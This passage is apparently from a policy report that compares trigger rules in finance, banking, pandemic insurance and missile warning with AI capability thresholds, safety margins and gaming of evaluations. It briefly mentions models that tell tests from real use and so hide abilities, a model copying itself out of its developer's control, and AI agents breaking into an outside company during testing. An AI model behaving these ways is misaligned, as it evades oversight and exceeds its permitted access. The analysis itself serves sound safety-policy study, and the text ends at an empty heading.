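Whether the rule leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. In the 2017 draft, people trade to share risk, and a halt harms them. For example, a pension fund that has lost money may need to sell shares to an investor who is better able to bear the risk. Both gain from the sale, and a halt prevents it. By 2024, Chen and colleagues had also allowed for people who speculate on mistaken beliefs, whom a halt can protect from their own errors. A halt triggered only by prices stops both kinds of trading alike, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive if irrational speculation matters enough compared with risk sharing.

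### China, January 2016

China adopted a market-wide halt rule after a turbulent 2015 and abandoned it within a week. The rule tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5 percent before 2:45 p.m., trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it rose or fell 7 percent, the market closed for the day (China Daily, 2016).

The circuit breaker fired on its first day, Monday 4 January. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. Trading then resumed for only about seven minutes before reaching the second threshold, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On Thursday 7 January, trading stopped at about 9:42 a.m. and the market closed at around 10:00, half an hour after opening. Investors could trade for only about 15 of those 30 minutes.

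That night the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. It denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that the harm outweighed the benefit. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported that the commission also said the rule had a "magnet effect", because investors sold as the index neared a threshold. Shanghai's main index rose 1.97 percent the next day. This fits the regulator's explanation, but Shanghai shares had lost 12 percent since 31 December (BOFIT, 2016), and a rebound after such a steep fall may have had nothing to do with the rule.

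Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator could have learned about both problems from the American halts of 1997, when the two thresholds were falls of roughly 4.5 and 7 percent, almost the same as China's, and the second, like China's, closed the market until the next day. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen argues that China should have allowed a wider range than the United States because its prices normally move more.

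The second threshold was probably the more damaging part of the design. When the index fell 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, which was supposed to calm investors. But they knew that a further drop of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, and the pause gave them time to prepare sell orders.

### Single-stock halts, August 2015

The American price bands worked poorly on Monday 24 August 2015. According to *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff, more than 20 percent of S&P 500 companies reached a low at least 10 percent below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes. The single-stock rule triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, but the market-wide rule was not triggered.

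According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those halts were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many securities and trade like a stock. These halts affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each, while 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

Normally, a fund's price stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this with much confidence if they don't know what the holdings are worth. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the funds' underlying securities, so traders lacked prices they needed to value the funds. The funds' prices plunged, which triggered halts in the funds themselves.

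This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks was also extremely volatile, even though all its holdings opened on time. The length of the halts may have mattered too. In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, a critic complains that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds resumed trading and were then halted again.

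### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide rule fired for the first time since 1997 as COVID-19 spread and the price of oil collapsed. It fired four times in ten days, always at Level 1.

| Date in 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
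| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The halts clearly worked mechanically. The exchanges stopped trading in every stock promptly, and all S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Total volume in the opening and reopening auctions was close to normal opening volume in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market.

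The evidence that the halts calmed anyone is weaker. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, but three of the halts came in the first six minutes of the day. The group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile, so volatility might have dropped without a halt. The report is also inconsistent about how far it dropped. In the detailed analysis, volatility settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring, and only the exchange-traded products returned to roughly January levels, but the conclusions give the January level for the market in general. The group also consisted of the exchanges that run the rule, and large trading and investment firms advised it.

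It also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. Its main argument is that the index kept falling after each halt and reached a different low each day, so prices can't have been heading for the 7 percent threshold. But the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. Traders could rush to sell as the index nears 7 percent and then keep selling after the halt, as they did in China. The group's other evidence is that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and then turned back, which shows only that any magnet effect wasn't strong enough to bring the index to 7 percent that day.

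Only the 18 March halt gives much opportunity to study trading as the index neared the threshold, because the index slid towards it for about two hours. On 16 March the index reached the threshold in one second, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions. Index futures had reached their own limit overnight before each of the three early halts, so traders already knew that a halt was likely.

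WFE, the exchanges' trade body, studied individual trades and quotes around the four halts and reached a similar conclusion with a better method. Its researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased and prices carried more information once trading resumed. Researchers at the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, thought that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Chen suspects that the halts may not have been necessary. He saw no obvious signs of the market malfunctioning as it approached them, which could mean that prices were simply adjusting to terrible news.

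### How strong the evidence for a magnet effect is

Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trading data from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far S&P 500 futures were from the next threshold at each moment, which let them use days without a halt. As prices neared the threshold, they became more volatile, further sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. Volatility also rose faster the closer prices got to the threshold, as the model predicts.

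These results have two weaknesses. A falling market tends to be volatile anyway, so some of the pattern would probably appear without a halt rule. There is also little evidence from close to the threshold. The Working Group counted only five days since the single-stock price bands began in 2013 on which the S&P 500 fell by 6 percent or more, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. This count is a poor guide to the effects of market-wide halts, because most of the studies concern single stocks or futures, and many come from Asian exchanges that limit how far a stock can move in a day. The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger for stocks than for futures, where some researchers have found a mild tendency for prices to reverse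 near the limit. The list includes one study of the Chinese halts of January 2016 that found a magnet effect and another that did not.

Most of this research lacks a good comparison with what would have happened without the rule. One exception is a study by Brogaard and Roshak, which compared American stocks that had single-stock halts after 2010 with stocks that did not. They found that well-informed traders stayed away from prices near the threshold to avoid setting off a halt, which is indirect evidence against a magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz found evidence pointing the other way in the October 1997 halt, when traders cancelled buy orders in the last nine minutes before the threshold was reached.

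Trading halts therefore probably do attract prices toward their thresholds in some markets and under some rules. This seems most likely where an ordinary bad day can reach the threshold and a slightly larger move brings a long closure. The case that a 15-minute halt at 7 percent attracts prices in the United States is much weaker.

### Halting on something other than price

A large fall in prices can mean that the market has broken down, or that it is working and the news is bad. Chen argues that price alone is therefore a poor basis for a halt, and that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorder.

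*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes a halt that begins when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In its model, an ordinary price rule produces a magnet effect, with extra turbulence before a halt, and the volatility rule reduces that turbulence. The paper presents this as a first step towards a better design. The model doesn't show how traders would behave once they were used to the new rule.

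*Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when an order damages liquidity too badly. Liquidity is roughly how easily people can trade without moving the price, so this trigger is closer to the breakdown that Brady's task force wanted to prevent. The paper also treats Nasdaq's price bands as a substitute that is easier to implement, and predicts that the two kinds of halt will often coincide. Price is a worse warning sign than liquidity, but it is easier to measure and may be close enough.

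Regulators could also make the threshold uncertain. Sifat and Mohamad describe a later model by Subrahmanyam in which the regulator adds some randomness, so that traders can't anticipate a halt and withdraw just before it. But then nobody can plan for the halt. After March 2020, members of the industry who had doubted whether trading should halt so early in the morning came to value a simple, certain rule.

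### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The reliability of trading halts is weak evidence that companies will obey their own AI triggers. Anyone can look up the S&P 500, and it depends on so many people's trades that one trader would find it extremely difficult to push it down 7 percent. A capability score comes from an occasional test that a developer usually designs and runs on its own model, and may keep private. The developer can affect the score by deciding what to test and how much effort to put into the test. If an exchange ignored its threshold, everyone would know within seconds, but a developer could ignore its own for months before anyone outside found out, if anyone ever did.

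The magnet effect doesn't carry over to AI in its original form either. It needs many traders who can see the threshold approaching and whose selling brings it closer. An AI developer might also rush, for instance by releasing a model before a stricter test takes effect. That could be dangerous because the model would get less scrutiny, but an early release doesn't make the model more capable, so it doesn't set off the trigger unless competitors respond by speeding up their own work.

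A Level 1 halt lasts about 15 minutes and stops everyone, so no trader loses business to another who carries on. An AI pause may last weeks or months and usually binds one company. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, nothing obliged its competitors to wait. The C/L cut-off described earlier also means that a more disruptive response needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. Losing fifteen minutes of trading does little harm compared with a market breakdown, so a crude warning sign that is often wrong can still be good enough. A pause of several months needs a much more accurate warning sign or a much larger harm to prevent.

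Exchanges also know when they will reopen. During the halt on 18 March 2020, NYSE told traders that its markets would reopen at 13:11:17. The 15-minute halt was meant to give people time, so it could end on schedule whether or not they had become calmer. An AI pause that lasts until a safeguard works has no known end date. A timed pause makes more sense for AI when the purpose is also to give people time, such as half an hour for staff to find out whether an alert is real.

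A justified AI pause may achieve much more than a justified trading halt, because it can remove the danger that prompted it. The four halts in March 2020 did nothing about the pandemic or the oil price that made people sell, and the index eventually fell further after each one. If a developer withholds a model that could help someone build a weapon, it removes the danger from that model for as long as it keeps the weights secure.

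### Lessons that still apply

One lesson from trading halts that doesn't depend on prices or crowds is that a rule changes the behaviour its designers used to set the threshold. Before a capability threshold exists, a developer has good reason to show how skilled its model is. Afterwards, a high score can delay a release. Earlier test results are therefore a poor guide to how often the trigger will fire, just as past prices are for a new halt rule. With halts, the likely error is that the rule fires more often than expected, whereas a capability trigger may fire too rarely.

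The distance between thresholds also matters. In both 1997 and 2016, a mild halt came shortly before one that closed the market, and people used the time in between to sell. Many AI frameworks have a moderate response at one level and a drastic one at the next. If the levels are close together, a developer that reaches the first has a reason to finish whatever the second would forbid. A wider gap would make this less urgent but delay the drastic response, so it might be safer to restrict that activity from the first level.

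The Dow's 250-point threshold shows how a fixed threshold can become outdated as conditions change. An AI rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute could have the same problem, since developers can reach that amount more easily as computing gets cheaper. The exchanges solved the problem by switching to percentages and recalculating the thresholds every day. AI capabilities have no equally simple unit, which is a reason to write a review date for each threshold into the rule.

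Partial halts can cause problems when other things depend on what they stop. On 24 August 2015, funds became hard to price because many of the stocks they held were not trading. Before a developer writes a rule that suspends a model, it should find out what else relies on that model, especially if security teams use it to monitor other systems.

The exchanges also practise halts through market-wide tests, which their data services run four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20 percent fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, before they had ever needed one. An AI developer could rehearse a halt by giving staff a mock test result above the threshold and timing how long they take to stop the work.

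## Warning signs that come late, fire falsely or miss the danger

AI developers have no warning sign as quick and simple as a stock index, so they must choose between early but crude signs and convincing but late ones.

### Four kinds of warning sign

| Warning sign | What it measures | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of calculations that go into training a model | Before training starts |
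| Capability evaluation | What the model can do in a test | During or after training |
| Incident | Harm, or a near miss, that has already happened | Once people are using the model, inside or outside the company |
| Risk estimate | The probability and size of future harm | At any time, but with more guesswork early on |

Training compute is the easiest to measure. For most language models,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

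where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly below the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. With 17 trillion tokens it would be slightly above, although nobody would expect that difference to make it dangerous.

Compute triggers can easily cause false alarms, because a developer can use as much compute on a harmless model as on a dangerous one. They are probably also becoming more likely to miss dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model do more calculation while it works on an answer. A rule that counts only the compute used in initial training would miss these gains.

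Capability evaluations measure danger more directly, but a model failing a test is reassuring only if any dangerous model would have passed it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls the usual reasoning an inability argument, in which testers give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, then conclude that it can't do the dangerous task.

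Painter, METR's policy director, thought this was becoming harder for almost every danger. His colleagues had tried to design AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as experts did in the first two hours. Once a model passes every practical test, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability and must instead show that the safeguards work. He also warned that companies can publish many test results without claiming to have found the limit of what their model can do. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

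Painter suggests using incident reports or data on how people use a model when tests no longer help. Incidents are persuasive because the harm is real, but they come late. That delay may be tolerable for fraud, but with a biological weapon the first incident could be the catastrophe. A trigger would therefore have to rely on near misses, such as a user's failed attempt to get advice on making such a weapon. If nobody looks for near misses, none will be reported, and people will mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

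A risk estimate can include everything the other signs leave out, such as whether people could get the same help from a search engine. A simple one for weapons might be

expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

If each of these three numbers could plausibly be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7. The true figure behind an estimate of $10 billion might then be anywhere from $1.5 billion to $67 billion. Karnofsky expects judgement calls to play a large role however good the modelling becomes. A threshold for estimated risk may therefore look precise but still leave the decision to whoever makes the estimate.

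Developers can combine these signs, for example by using compute to decide when to run tests. This makes sense because an unnecessary test is much less disruptive than an unnecessary pause.

### Safety margins

A safety margin makes the rule fire before a model reaches the dangerous capability. One reason to have a margin is that test scores are imprecise. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true ability reaches 70 points, and its test scores vary around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how the choice of threshold affects a model that has just become dangerous and a harmless one at 62 points.

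| Threshold | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm for the harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 5% |
| 65 | 16% | 27% |
| 60 | 2% | 66% |

A margin of 10 points almost eliminates the misses, but the harmless model then sets off the alarm about two times in three. A more precise test would reduce both kinds of error.

The margin also has to allow for progress. If models improve by *r* points a month, the developer tests them every *t* months, safeguards take *b* months to build, and the standard deviation of the scores is *s*, then a cautious margin is

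margin = r(t + b) + 2s

If a model improves by 2 points a month, is tested every 3 months and needs safeguards that take 4 months to build, the margin is 24 points, given the same imprecise scores. The threshold would be 46, which the model would reach a year before it became dangerous. If it improved twice as fast, the margin would have to be 38 points.

A developer willing to delay a release until the safeguards are ready can leave out *b*, which reduces the original margin from 24 points to 16. It then has fewer false alarms but may have to wait longer after a true one.

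Anthropic's original plan used compute in a similar way. It called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer before the danger level. If a model narrowly passed one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and would still have to grow another 1.5 times to reach that level. This assumes that ability rises predictably with effective compute. If a dangerous skill appears suddenly, the buffer may give no warning.

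A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by setting two thresholds. At the lower one, staff start building the safeguards, and at the higher one the safeguards must be in place. Starting early takes some staff time, but it doesn't delay a harmless model or make it less useful to customers.

### The grey zone

Anthropic's policy in 2025 also contained a margin, because it placed the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

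In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific or technical education. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model had been far enough below this threshold to rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks used to test for this ability, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It also noted that judging a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

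The safeguards included software that screened questions and answers and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic expected the screening to block some legitimate questions and to need a moderate amount of extra computing power, but released the model anyway. If it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could remove the extra protections.

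This precautionary trigger worked roughly as its designers intended, although the rule was not the only reason for the protections. After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had decided to protect its next frontier model in this way, whether or not it proved necessary, to be prepared and gain practice.

More than nine months later, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a lot of effort to find out. He thought there could be a very wide "grey zone" between being able to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. He now believed he had been mistaken to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, but late enough for them to persuade governments to act.

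A long stay in the grey zone doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe, as drug companies must for a medicine, would keep the safeguards while the doubt remained. But by the C/L cut-off, "we can't rule it out" was a reasonable basis for safeguards that let the release go ahead, and would be weak grounds for stopping work for a year.

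### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial close to the safe laboratory test on novices that Karnofsky had suggested. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in versions without the software that normally blocks dangerous answers.

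The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training in safety and using AI, but had to find out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to use. Five tasks used a harmless virus to model the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

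Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

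People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over time, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. The models gave good instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

The main result is weak evidence that the risk was low, because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 630 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

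It is also unclear how closely the trial resembles a real attempt. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they were ordinary novices, and a more determined or skilful user might get much more out of the same models. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

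The trial also took too long to guide the release of any particular model. Opus 4 was one of the models available to participants, but they began work the month after its release, and the results appeared about nine months after the release. A rule that depended on such a trial would either delay a release for most of a year or apply to a model that many customers no longer used. Trials like this are probably more useful for checking the quick tests. If models do very well on written questions but help little in the laboratory, a developer has a reason to rely less on the questions.

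### Bank capital, which fell too late

A rule can fail because a known danger is hard to measure. It can also fail because circumstances change in a way its drafters did not foresee, a weakness known as brittleness. Older triggers in banking, public health and missile defence have failed, or nearly failed, because of brittleness.

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it had and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, regulators had neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. They had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks.

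GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action against specific unsafe practices. It didn't want regulators to focus on capital, because capital in its sample had typically fallen only after other problems developed.

Congress introduced mandatory triggers later that year, under the name "prompt corrective action", but tied them mainly to capital, the slower warning sign. A bank became "undercapitalised" if its total capital fell below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and it then had to produce a plan to restore its capital. If a stricter measure of capital fell to 2 percent of total assets, regulators generally had to close the bank within 90 days. The law also allowed regulators to act on bad loans or poor management, but gave them more discretion over whether to do so, and they made little use of this power.

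Few banks failed in the years before 2007, so nobody had tested the rule in a severe crisis. GAO warned again in February 2007 that capital was a lagging indicator. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between 2006 and the third quarter of 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure caused a loss to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without reaching a capital threshold. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters below the threshold, which left little time for any response to work. Regulators told GAO that the system wasn't designed for such a steep decline.

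The triggers may have helped despite these numbers. The banks that reached them were already among the weakest, and a bank that raised capital early to stay above the threshold would not appear in the count. Regulators said the rule encouraged banks to raise capital early and made closures more orderly. However, the banks that failed after going through the process caused losses about as large, relative to their assets, as those that failed without it.

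Better information was available. GAO found that measures of loan quality and ready cash helped predict failure. Regulators had also put more than 80 percent of the failed banks on a watch list, on average more than a year before they failed. But in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or reached a capital threshold. The rule fired too late, but this doesn't show that discretion would have been better, because the people who saw the trouble earlier often did too little about it.

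An AI trigger based on serious incidents would have the same weakness as one based on bank capital. By the time an incident occurs, it may be too late for a safeguard to help. GAO suggested adding earlier triggers. For AI, that might mean requiring preparations when test scores are rising quickly, even if they are still below the danger level.

### Pandemic bonds, which had too many conditions

The World Bank created a fund for pandemics after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when money had been slow to arrive. In 2017 it added insurance, partly by selling bonds. Investors received interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and the World Bank would then send that money to poor countries.

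Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that fixed numerical conditions let a fund pay within days or weeks, because nobody has to assess the damage first, and make the decision less exposed to political pressure during a crisis. The World Bank's president promised in 2017 that cash would go out with the first case of Ebola. But the 386-page prospectus for the bank's pandemic bonds set much narrower conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

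The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for COVID-19:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that belonged to the World Bank's lending institutions.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of the total.
- The number of cases in those countries was growing exponentially.

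An outside company checked the growth condition using two weeks of data at a time. It found that the condition was first met in the period from 31 March to 13 April. In mid-April, about five weeks after the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic, the company announced that the bonds would pay. The World Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April and finished transferring it by the end of September.

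In its defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the bonds were triggered, 0.62 percent of the world total. This is less convincing because countries with few tests cannot be expected to find most of their cases. The bonds did reasonably well as a financial investment. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the fund paid out more in total than the public money it had received. The fund was created to provide money quickly, and its main failing was that it did not.

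The bonds never paid out for Ebola. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them were in that country. Strohecker quotes a World Bank official explaining that the bonds required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country. The conditions probably suited the 2014 epidemic better, because it spread across several countries.

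The fund also had a separate pot of cash, from which a committee could approve payments even for an outbreak that didn't fit the formula. The pot provided $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for another one in Congo in 2018.

The bonds' main weakness was that an outbreak had to meet every condition, so the payment had to wait for the slowest one. Meenan counts seven conditions. If a real emergency had a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all seven only 48 percent of the time. A rule that fires when any one condition is met is more prone to false alarms. If each of seven conditions had a 5 percent chance of being met in a harmless case, again independently, the rule would give a false alarm in about 30 percent of harmless cases.

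An AI trigger might require a high test score, agreement from outside experts and evidence of misuse. Each requirement might seem sensible on its own, but a rule that needs all three could hardly ever fire in time. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring all the conditions only for the most disruptive response and requiring only one for preparations.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

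Petrov gave several reasons in interviews years later. He thought an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. Much of what we know about his reasoning comes from these interviews, so the details may have become clearer in the retelling.

He stopped a false warning from going up the chain as a real one, at a time of great tension between the two countries. It is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war, because he had no power to launch missiles and more senior people would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

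Petrov could use information beyond the satellite's warning, such as what a real attack would probably look like. He also had good reason to doubt a single alarm, because attacks were so unlikely. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night was one in 100,000, and the satellites detected 99 percent of attacks but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack would be only about 1 percent.

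An automatic response would have been especially dangerous in Petrov's case because a false alarm could have caused the catastrophe the system was meant to warn about. Most responses to AI warning signs are much easier to reverse, so a company has less need for a person to approve them.

One correct refusal is also weak evidence that people are reliable in general. The bank regulators had independent information too, and many still failed to act. Petrov had no commercial reason to call the alarm false, whereas a manager who dismisses a warning about a model may get to release it. Someone who reviews AI alarms should have information beyond the test score and preferably no stake in the release.

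### Dangers that fall between AI triggers

Most AI companies set separate thresholds for each hazard, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Mengesha describes several situations that these frameworks don't explicitly cover. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control without being able to improve itself further. A model could contribute to either situation while staying below every threshold, much as the Ebola outbreak in Congo was deadly but did not meet the bonds' conditions.

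Longer lists of hazards help only up to a point. Karnofsky deliberately kept his list short, and left out some abilities because he expected another one on the list to give early warning of them. This works if abilities arrive in roughly the expected order. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", meaning a system may do very well on some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. The order may therefore be unreliable.

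Painter worries about the automation of AI research because, if AI can speed up its own improvement, a developer can no longer be confident about what its models will be unable to do. A partial solution could therefore be to require stronger safeguards against every hazard, including combinations of abilities that nobody has listed, once models reach a threshold for this one ability. This would do little about a strange combination that appeared before the threshold was reached.

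A rule that applies only before a model's release leaves another gap. A model can cause harm while it is still inside the company, because someone might steal its weights or it might damage outside systems during a test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Capability evaluations are an awkward warning sign of this danger because the developer has to run the model to get a result. Safeguards for testing therefore need to depend on something known earlier, such as training compute or the previous model's scores. This would cause many false alarms, but isolating a test more strictly is usually less disruptive than delaying a release.

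Rules triggered by one large event can also miss harm that builds up gradually. If a trigger requires a single incident that costs $1 billion, 10,000 incidents of $1 million each would never set it off, despite costing $10 billion in total. Mengesha mentions psychological harm to vulnerable people, which might emerge slowly from long use of a model. A developer could watch for such harms by counting complaints or incidents over time and setting a threshold for the total or the rate. But individual cases may not look alarming, and people may not realise that the model contributed to them.

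### Safeguards that cover unlisted dangers

A trigger's brittleness matters less if the response protects against more than the danger that triggered it. For example, if strong security stops thieves from taking a model's weights, they can't misuse any of the model's abilities, including ones that no test has found. A trigger based on biological weapons could therefore lead a company to protect against other misuse that its policy doesn't mention.

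Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards show how much this varies. The software that blocked answers was meant only for a narrow group of weapons. The security controls were broader. Anthropic found that limiting how fast data could leave its systems forced it to learn how data moved through them, which helped it detect other problems. This is the company's own assessment, but Karnofsky is concerned that the same work took attention away from more ordinary security.

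Security also can't protect against harm from people who are allowed to use the model, or from a model acting within its permissions. It can also be a heavy burden for a small developer. Painter recalls someone at a company with about 30 staff who said meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping research and moving the whole team onto security.

Broad safeguards are well suited to crude warning signs such as training compute. If a harmless model triggers them, the developer has still improved its security, and much of that work will protect the next model too. A filter for one kind of weapon is worth much less after a false alarm, so it should be triggered by a more specific test.

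## Gaming: how those who are measured respond

A crude warning sign can be wrong by accident. Attaching consequences to its result adds another source of error, because the people affected have a reason to change the result.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. People now call this Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

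Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure matches the real goal imperfectly. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a weapons test. That version is probably a little safer than the others, but it probably also got a lucky result, so its score understates the danger. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the normal range but fails outside it. Written biology questions may separate weak models from average ones but be useless for comparing models that answer nearly all of them correctly.

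Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, companies with few incident reports may tend to be safer, but discouraging reports won't make a company safer. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in adversarial Goodhart, somebody deliberately games the measure.

Gaming a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that harm is more likely when large gaps between the measure and the goal are relatively common. With an AI trigger, a falsely low score would be harmful if it led people to drop safeguards they would otherwise have kept.

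A simple calculation shows why the size of the response matters. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost the developer D, and that lowering the measured score by one point costs it k, whether in staff time, a worse product or the risk of a scandal. If the developer cares only about these amounts, it will lower the score whenever the model is less than

D/k

points over the threshold. If D is 10 and k is 2, models up to 5 points over the threshold will appear to be below it. If D is 60, the range grows to 30 points. A 10-point safety margin would still catch a dangerous model in the first case but not in the second. A harsher response therefore makes its own warning sign less reliable, unless the sign also becomes harder to distort.

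Most developers presumably also care about honesty and safety, which raises k. But this effect can appear even if nobody lies, because people who dread a result tend to look harder for reasons to doubt it.

This is roughly the reverse of the magnet effect, in which fear of a halt moves prices towards the threshold faster. It isn't always bad. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data and the model really can't help anyone build a weapon, the rule has worked. The response is a problem when it lowers the measurement without reducing the danger.

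### Staying just below the line

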